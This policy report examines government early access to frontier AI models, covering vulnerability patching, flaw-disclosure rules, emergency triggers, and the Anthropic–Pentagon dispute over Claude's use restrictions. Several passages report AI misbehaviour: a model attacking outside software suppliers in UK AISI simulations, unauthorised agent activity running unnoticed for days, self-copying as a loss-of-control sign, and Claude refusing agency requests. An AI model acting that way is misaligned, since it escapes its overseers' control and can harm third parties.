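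Anthropic expected many more patches because most of the reports were still within their 90-day window, and it thought it had missed some that maintainers released without an announcement. But it admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Its average repair time of two weeks is probably too low, since it may cover only the flaws that already had patches and so leave out those that take longer to fix.

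In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low repair rate, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without details. A low rate after six weeks is not that strange, and publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. But he is right that outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The British and American government tests do not settle that point, because they mostly measured how well models exploit flaws.

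On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with widely used software makes sense because one repair protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

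Restricted access may not be the main obstacle for many defenders. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers to fix it.

### What has section 2 of the order delivered?

Section 2 gave most of the agencies involved until 2 July to act. CISA acted early, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. The directive tells civilian federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Agencies assess each flaw against four criteria. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to repair it and must check whether an intruder has already used it, according to CyberScoop. The longest deadline is 60 days, according to Inside Privacy.

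Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines, so there has been almost no time to measure compliance. The directive does not bind hospitals, banks or utilities.

The Treasury-led clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. Anyone can report a flaw to it through VINCE, an online system built at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle's software, which CISA released in August, removes duplicates and checks whether reports are valid. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing an official, that government and industry engineers then decide which flaws matter most and work on fixes. The engineers cannot order a company to repair anything.

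The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but it did not say how many had been received or repaired and declined to name the companies involved. In September CISA moved its flaw reports to a new version of the reporting system that it manages itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). The upgrade should make reporting easier, but it is little indication of how many flaws get fixed.

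Outside experts disagree about whether Gold Eagle is needed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding-security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. His point about CISA is reasonable, since Congress gave it this role and the administration has cut its staff. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic, saw value in removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

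Companies also worry about liability when they share cyber information. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects them from it, but the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

The help for small operators, such as rural hospitals, is the least visible part of section 2. CISA does not appear to have published how many of these operators have received a covered frontier model. A hospital that buys all its software and has one technician would have limited use for a model that finds flaws in source code. It probably needs a short list of urgent patches and someone to install them, and Gold Eagle could at least supply the list.

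### How much warning time is there?

A rough estimate adds the government's head start to the time it takes open-weight developers to catch up:

*warning time* = *government access before release* + *open-weight lag*

The order allows up to 30 days of access. In July 2026 UK AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Together, the access period and this lag would give officials roughly five to eight months before anyone could download a model with comparable abilities.

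This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The government gets the full 30 days.** With one week, the range falls to a little over four to seven months.
- **Partners and the public get the model together.** If UK AISI's lag runs from public release, a month-long partner stage would add a month of warning.
- **The lag stays the same.** It has shrunk since 2025 and may keep shrinking.
- **Attackers wait for a download.** They could instead steal the weights, defeat the safeguards of a public model, or work for a state with a strong model of its own.

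Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Axios described as nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, gives a rough check. If Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as planned, they came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 185 days, or about six months, after Anthropic first used it internally. The check is rough because Axios did not describe the two models as equal, and GLM-5.3 may owe part of its score to memorised exploits.

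Five to eight months looks long enough to repair a single flaw. Anthropic's average for writing a patch was two weeks. In 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop. Together that is about two months. (Adding an average to a median is crude, but good enough for comparing months with weeks.)

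The slowest organisations and the number of flaws are the bigger problems. Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations of all kinds found that they had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38%. Power stations and hospitals are probably slower than average, because they often cannot stop a machine to update it. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, caused a global emergency. A US government review board later said it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

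If the confirmed share holds for the unchecked findings, Anthropic's scan found nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. If maintainers made all 75 patches in the 45 days between the launch of Project Glasswing and the May update, they were fixing about 50 flaws a month. At that rate, they would fix 400, or roughly a tenth, in eight months. They would have to work almost ten times faster to clear the backlog in that time, before a comparable model became freely available, and the backlog would keep growing. The patching rate has probably risen since May, but new flaws are also arriving faster. The main public catalogue had added over 67,000 in 2026 by 18 September, with about 96,000 forecast for the year, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026).

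Some flaws come with no warning. In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches arrived an average of seven days after the first exploits. Operators need other ways to protect systems they cannot patch in time, such as disconnecting them from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping records that reveal an intruder. These steps also protect against undiscovered flaws, so they are probably the best use of a short warning.

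### Should officials report a flaw or keep it?

An agency that uses an early model to find a security flaw can report it for repair or keep it secret for spying and cyberattacks. In July the NSA (2026), CISA, and Japanese and Dutch agencies published advice on how organisations should work with researchers who report flaws. The NSA also keeps some flaws secret for its own operations.

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs this choice. The White House published its current charter in November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Suppose an NSA tester uses an unreleased model to find one in a popular internet router:

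1. The tester's agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA itself runs, and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If they still disagree after discussion, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon and the CIA. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council's staff.
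4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations against how many people use the router, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but outsiders can't check how often the board chooses it. American intelligence officials have said that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first gone through the process in an earlier year. The officials did not say how many flaws the agencies kept secret.

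Strong AI models could find more flaws than a process like this can handle. By May, people had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws found by Anthropic's scan of open-source code, 28 times as many as the US government disclosed in all of 2023. A board that considers flaws one at a time could not handle that many without rules set in advance, such as automatic disclosure for anything in widely used open-source code.

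The charter also recognises that agreements with private companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government may disclose. Section 3 of the 2026 order provides for nondisclosure terms to protect developers. Those terms presumably cover the model itself, but the framework is unpublished, so it is unclear whether they could also delay a report about a flaw in someone else's software.

Whether a government should keep a flaw secret depends mainly on how soon somebody else would find it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also writing in 2017, studied a different set of flaws and estimated 15% to 20% a year. Both studies predate models that can search for flaws by themselves. If anyone can download a comparable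 model within eight months, many more people can run the same search, and an annual review of a kept flaw may come too late.

An intelligence officer could answer that a few months of access to an enemy's network may be worth the risk, and that fixing one flaw hardly matters when software contains thousands. That argument is reasonable for an obscure product used mainly by a hostile army, but much weaker for the router, because American homes and hospitals would stay exposed too. On balance, early access seems to strengthen the case for disclosure, and the board should at least review each flaw it keeps secret before it expects open-weight models to match the early-access ones.

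Britain has a similar process, which its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018. GCHQ also starts from a preference for disclosure. The head of its defensive arm, the NCSC, chairs the board that handles hard cases.

### What would trigger an emergency plan?

Most published emergency plans begin when something harmful happens, or when officials suspect that it has. None of the main ones ties a response to a model's test result:

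| Danger | Plan or exercise | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016, with a draft update in 2024) | An incident likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety |
| Cyberattack | EU cyber crisis blueprint (2025) | A large-scale incident affecting several member states |
| Attack on or through AI systems | CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (2025) | A voluntary report from a company or agency |
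| Biological attack or outbreak | US Biological Incident Annex (2023) | A suspected or confirmed biological incident |
| Outbreak | Britain's Exercise Pegasus (2025) | Cases of a fictional new virus |

Officials with advance access may know months before an incident that it has become more likely, so waiting for it to happen before acting wastes that access. Waiting is still sensible for sending ambulances or closing schools.

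**Cyberattacks.** CISA's AI playbook drew on two exercises in 2024 in which officials and company staff practised responding to an AI-related incident. The playbook explains what information to share and with whom, but taking part is voluntary. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's general playbooks for cyber incidents. The NSA's classified benchmark is the closest thing to a test-based trigger, but the order does not require anyone to strengthen a power grid's defences in response to a high score.

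On biological misuse, developers have tied test results to action more clearly than governments have. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced stronger safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a new model would give a novice serious help with biological weapons. Government plans instead depend on doctors, laboratories or investigators noticing something suspicious, and by then a pathogen may already be spreading.

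Officials could act earlier by making companies that sell custom DNA screen their customers and orders. The AI Action Plan recommended requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that do so, and Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Neither measure depends on a model's score. A government could decide in advance to make screening compulsory for every supplier if a trial showed that a model improved novices' laboratory work by a large enough amount. The published trials are too slow for a 30-day review, so officials would have to rely on quicker tests at first.

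**Loss of control** is the least developed area. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, refers to AI safety risks, but the public text has no threshold based on a model's behaviour. Researchers at RAND led by Elika Somani proposed in 2025 that governments and developers agree beforehand on warning signs, who must be told, and how to contain a system. In another RAND exercise, players acted as senior American officials during a major cyberattack and did not know at first whether people or an AI system were behind it. A plan that assumes a human enemy would work poorly in that situation, since there may be nobody to deter or negotiate with.

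The natural indicator is unauthorised behaviour, such as an agent attacking outside systems or copying itself. This needs constant monitoring. In UK AISI's July incident, some of the activity continued for up to three days before staff noticed. Once somebody notices, a closed model can be stopped quickly. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone within about five hours of the Commerce Department's letter. Officials cannot have an open-weight model taken offline for everyone, so a plan for one has to concentrate on protecting the likely targets.

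The response to Mythos Preview suggests how much time plans agreed in advance could save. Trump signed his order 56 days after Anthropic announced the model, CISA issued its directive after 64 days and Gold Eagle opened after 98. Officials knew about the model before the announcement, so their delay was longer than these figures. If the next developer gives the government the model 30 days before the partners, a response at that speed would begin only after the partners had it.

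An automatic trigger could set off an expensive response after a lucky run or a faulty test, and a developer might share less if a high score always led to restrictions on its product. These are good reasons to start with inexpensive steps that officials can easily reverse. For example, if a model became the first to complete a hard cyber range and a second set of runs confirmed the result, CISA could be required to warn infrastructure operators within 48 hours, put extra staff on call and shorten patching deadlines for a month. More expensive measures, such as taking equipment offline, could wait for evidence of real attacks.

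## How does early access feed military and intelligence use?

No public evidence shows that a government has taken a copy of a model supplied for testing and used it in an operation. But the agencies that help to test models also use them, and at least one American intelligence agency reportedly used a frontier model that the public could not buy. Some of the links between testing and use are well documented, while others are only plausible:

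| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| NSA and Pentagon staff help CAISI to test models | Official, from NIST's list of taskforce members |
| The US military has used Claude in operations since 2024 | Official, from a federal appeals court |
| The NSA used Mythos Preview | Press reports |
| Test results help officials choose models for operations | Plausible, but no published document shows it |
| Officials use a test copy in an operation | Plausible, but no public evidence |

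The appeals court's statement appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The last link depends on whether the unpublished August framework forbids operational use, allows it or does not mention it.

### From a commercial model to a classified network

A commercial model goes through roughly five steps before soldiers or analysts can use it on secret data. Claude is the best-documented example because Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes much of the process.

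Military and intelligence use starts with a contract. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered the use of AI across the department.

Both the company and its product then need security approval. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data, while Secret data requires Level 6.

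Someone has to host the model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. After handing over a model, Anthropic cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. This is close to the government holding the weights, although a contractor or cloud company may have the copy.

Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

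Finally, the two sides have to agree on rules of use. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

### Which steps does early access shorten?

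Early access mainly saves time on testing. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models.

An office that first sees a model on launch day has only the 30 days before Hegseth's deadline to test it. If the government gets a model on 1 September and the public gets it on 1 November, the deadline is 1 December, 91 days after the government first got it. The deadline therefore gives the military a good reason to want models before their release, apart from any concern about their dangers.

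Early access might also help with hosting. CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and a model that already runs on one secure system is probably easier to install on another. Early access does little to speed up the contract or the company's clearance. A new developer facing 18 months of vetting would miss the 30-day target no matter how early it shared its model. An established developer already has its clearance, so early access probably helps the military most with companies it already buys from.

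Even the time saved on testing may be less than 61 days. Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software, so an improved version is a new model that the Pentagon has to test again. The officials who receive a model for a safety review may also be unable to share the model or their results with the office that buys models for the military. The deadline starts at public release, so it does not clearly apply to a model that is never publicly released, such as Mythos Preview.

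### What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about?

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy then required similar "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

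Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. As models improve, the first objection could disappear, but the second would probably get stronger.

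Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If he was right, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military planned to do than about who would decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department.

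There is a reasonable case for his position. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Few commanders would want to depend on that in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon here, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. But a customer with an unsuitable supplier usually chooses another one, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude.

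On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

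Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

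### Who replaced Anthropic, and on what terms?

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

OpenAI's terms look surprisingly close to the ones the Pentagon rejected. Its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to principles it published in July, which are quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

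The difference may lie in the wording. The autonomous weapons language OpenAI published in February applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy without asking the supplier, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place if that policy changed. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his company's place. Outsiders would need the full contracts to judge whether he was right.

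### Why did two courts reach opposite results?

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each one in a different court:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Malicious intent | Required | Not required |
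| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural failures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent ban on enforcing the designation | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that nothing in the record gave the Pentagon a reason to expect sabotage. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, but the government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights by making a public example of it, and had denied it a fair process. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from the company.

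The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused to suspend the other designation in April. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

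The D.C. Circuit's September ruling accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority upheld the designation because the company trains Claude and could supply a changed version. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent.

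Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws, but the courts also read some facts differently. For example, Lin found it undisputed that an unnamed Anthropic executive had only questioned an operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

The appeals court's technical worry is reasonable. Tests can easily miss a refusal that happens only in rare conditions, and a refusal during combat could get people killed. But every developer's models carry the same risk. If the majority is right, the Pentagon could probably exclude almost any AI company that trains its models to refuse some requests.

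Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* interprets the ruling to mean that ordinary safety training and contractual limits can now count as "manipulation" of a product. This could affect the voluntary testing agreements. A CAISI tester might record a refusal as a safeguard working as intended, and a Pentagon buyer could use the same record as evidence against the supplier. No such case is public, but a developer's lawyers would be sensible to ask who sees the test results.

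### Where the case stood in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit's ruling left Anthropic out of much of the Pentagon's supply chain. The Pentagon can require contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, although they can generally keep using it elsewhere in their businesses. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove it only once a contracting officer instructs them to in writing. The California injunction still blocks the wider designation.

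Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

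In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they suggest Anthropic has a realistic chance.

The two sides were no closer in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have been describing older terms, since Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions but the two sides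 never signed the new contract.

### Did intelligence agencies use Mythos during the dispute?

Anthropic confirmed in court that it gave government partners access to Mythos Preview after its early briefings, but it did not name the partners. The press reported in April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. Judge Lin cited these reports, which makes them part of the court record but does not confirm them. Defense One later reported that some NSA analysts would lose access to Mythos in the June shutdown, which supports the claim that the NSA was using it.

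The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was apparently using a new Anthropic model while the department was trying to exclude the company. Michael's explanation in May was that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that the whole government was handling it because it could find and patch software flaws. Lin's was that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

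Both explanations could be partly right. An agency might distrust a supplier and still want to use its product to repair software, especially if the product is much better than the alternatives. It would be harder to justify giving a suspected saboteur's model access to secret networks.

Nothing public shows what the NSA did with Mythos. The use officials describe is finding flaws in American software. The same skill would help the agency break into foreign networks, and Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations. It is unknown whether the same terms covered Mythos.

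The military also used older Claude models in combat. Pentagon staff used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC's reporting in Freedom Bunker. This did not necessarily break Trump's order, because the six-month phase-out allowed some continued use. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that Claude also supported the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses.

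By December other parts of the government could officially get a newer version. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, for public-sector cybersecurity teams that pass its checks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). GovCloud can hold controlled data on weapons exports but is not a classified network. This is advance access in the sense that the public cannot use the model, but it comes through a product launch rather than a safety test.

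### Can an agency judge a model it also wants to use?

The NSA sets the threshold for covered frontier models and is also a likely customer for the strongest ones, which could distort its judgement. It might exaggerate a model's danger to justify early access, or to delay a public release and keep its advantage for longer. It might also play down a weakness in a model that its own analysts rely on.

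The Anthropic case contains a documented example of a similar conflict. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the supply-chain risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Although he said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, Lin found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether the same person should ever do both jobs. A frustrating negotiation could, however, affect an official's view of how dangerous the other side is.

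The NSA has faced this problem before. In 2014 NIST withdrew an NSA-promoted method for generating random numbers because cryptographers suspected that the NSA had built a weakness into it. President Obama's review group had recommended in 2013 separating the NSA's defensive branch from the rest of the agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

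Defenders of the NSA's role say that only an agency that attacks networks knows what would help an attacker. A tester without that experience might give a high score to a model that solves artificial puzzles, or miss a modest-looking skill that would save a hacker weeks. Separating testing from offensive work could also leave both with too few experts, since the government struggles to hire them.

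The agency also deserves some credit for a recent warning that it would have had good reason to withhold if it were interested only in breaking codes. On 2 December 2026 it warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a serious threat to the cryptography that protects confidential information, though not an immediate and widespread one. OpenAI and Anthropic then said they had independently found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026).

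Neither the NSA nor the companies published technical details, and it is unclear how long the agency knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone. It could have used them in the meantime, or still be using them. There is no evidence that it has, but outsiders would be unlikely to see any.

Britain shows that a government can partly separate testing AI's cyber capabilities from conducting cyber operations. UK AISI runs demanding cyber tests and leaves operations to GCHQ, but it works closely with GCHQ's defensive arm, the NCSC.

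### How reliable are these models in military work?

Armed forces rarely publish how a model performed in an operation, so there is little public evidence. Commanders used Claude in Iran, but that does not show that it helped them. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the disagreement over its restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The government did not dispute this, but positive feedback is weak evidence that a system will work in a crisis.

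The best results come from work that people can check. An analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems with 138 code repositories in 12 days. The firm says a review of this size used to take a larger team several months. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk, but Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

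Refusals are one kind of failure. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the D.C. Circuit later treated those refusals as a warning of what could happen in combat. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Users at least notice a refusal immediately and can turn to another tool.

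A model that gives confident but inconsistent advice is harder to detect. In 2024 Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth put five language models through a simulated military crisis and asked for open-ended advice instead of a choice from a list of actions. All five gave answers that differed in substance when the researchers repeated the question. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could also change the advice, even with the models' randomness set to zero. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a commander needs to know whether a model is consistent before relying on it, and a good score on a hacking test does not show that.

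Models that take actions can also exceed their orders, as GPT-6 Astra did when it attacked outside software suppliers in UK AISI's simulations. This matters to a military cyber unit, which has to control what it attacks because hitting a civilian hospital or a neutral country could be unlawful or widen a conflict. Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons concern the same problem, although no published test measures how Claude performs with a real weapon.

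### What is known about Britain and China?

Britain has published much more about testing frontier models than about using them in war. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive makes senior officers responsible for the risks of the AI their organisations use. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a network linking sensors and weapons by 2027, with AI helping to choose targets. That year the ministry also bought a secure cloud system from Google that can run without an internet connection and could in principle host a frontier model. No public evidence shows that UK AISI gives the armed forces the models it tests.

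British forces would also depend on American companies for the best models. A copy running on Britain's own isolated computers would keep working even if Washington objected, but Britain might not get the next version, which is a realistic concern given the September request to withhold models from UK AISI.

The Chinese military can get models more easily because it can download open-weight ones without a supplier's permission. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's Llama, an American model, to help with military intelligence. A year later Reuters found references to DeepSeek's models in Chinese military purchasing documents. Neither report shows how well the systems work or whether troops rely on them, and the military may never successfully use a system it asks to buy.

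The Chinese military may also get models before the public does, because China's pre-launch assessment does not cover services that a developer does not offer to the public. There is no public proof of this, and any such access would mostly be to Chinese models, which still trail the best American ones.

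## Does early access make conflict between states more or less likely?

Secret early access gives a state's rivals reason to suspect that it has a powerful AI model, or soon will, and that suspicion is enough to worry them even if the state never uses one. But officials with early access can also learn that a threat is smaller than they feared. No public evidence links advance access to a war or a military crisis, so most of the argument rests on theory and on cases that don't involve AI.

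### Why might a state attack before it falls behind?

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better by settling on roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and can gain by misrepresenting it. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so a weakening rival may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this happens when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can offer today makes up for what its rival expects to lose.

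A small model makes the reasoning easier to follow. Two states dispute something worth 1 in total. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p* and a later war with probability *p₂*. War costs it *c*, and it gives the future a weight of *d* and the present a weight of 1 − *d*. The best peaceful offer it can get today is everything. Later, its stronger rival will offer it only what it could get by fighting, *p₂* − *c*. It therefore attacks now if

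*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p₂* − *c*)

The numbers below are based on *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. They are only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities for real states.

| What the declining state expects | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Attack |
| Its chance will fall to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.505 | Wait |
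| 30% risk of a fall to 0.3, otherwise no change | 0.50 | 0.469 | Attack |
| 10% risk of a fall to 0.3, otherwise no change | 0.50 | 0.523 | Wait |

In the last two rows, the state does not know whether its rival is about to pull ahead. Waiting is worth 0.55 if nothing changes and 0.28 if the rival pulls ahead, so attacking becomes the better choice once the state puts the risk of that above about 19%. A government could therefore attack even if it thought a rival's breakthrough fairly unlikely. For the same reason, the rival can avert an attack by bringing the estimate down from 30% to 10%, even if it can't prove that it is harmless.

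Nuclear weapons change the result by raising *c*. A state that expects a later war to cost more than it could win can give in instead, so the worst future it faces is worth zero. With *p₂* at 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, attacking is no longer worthwhile once *c* reaches 0.5, and a nuclear war could easily cost more than the whole prize. Leaders also hold back when the costs are lower. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, but decided against it.

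### How much does a head start of weeks change?

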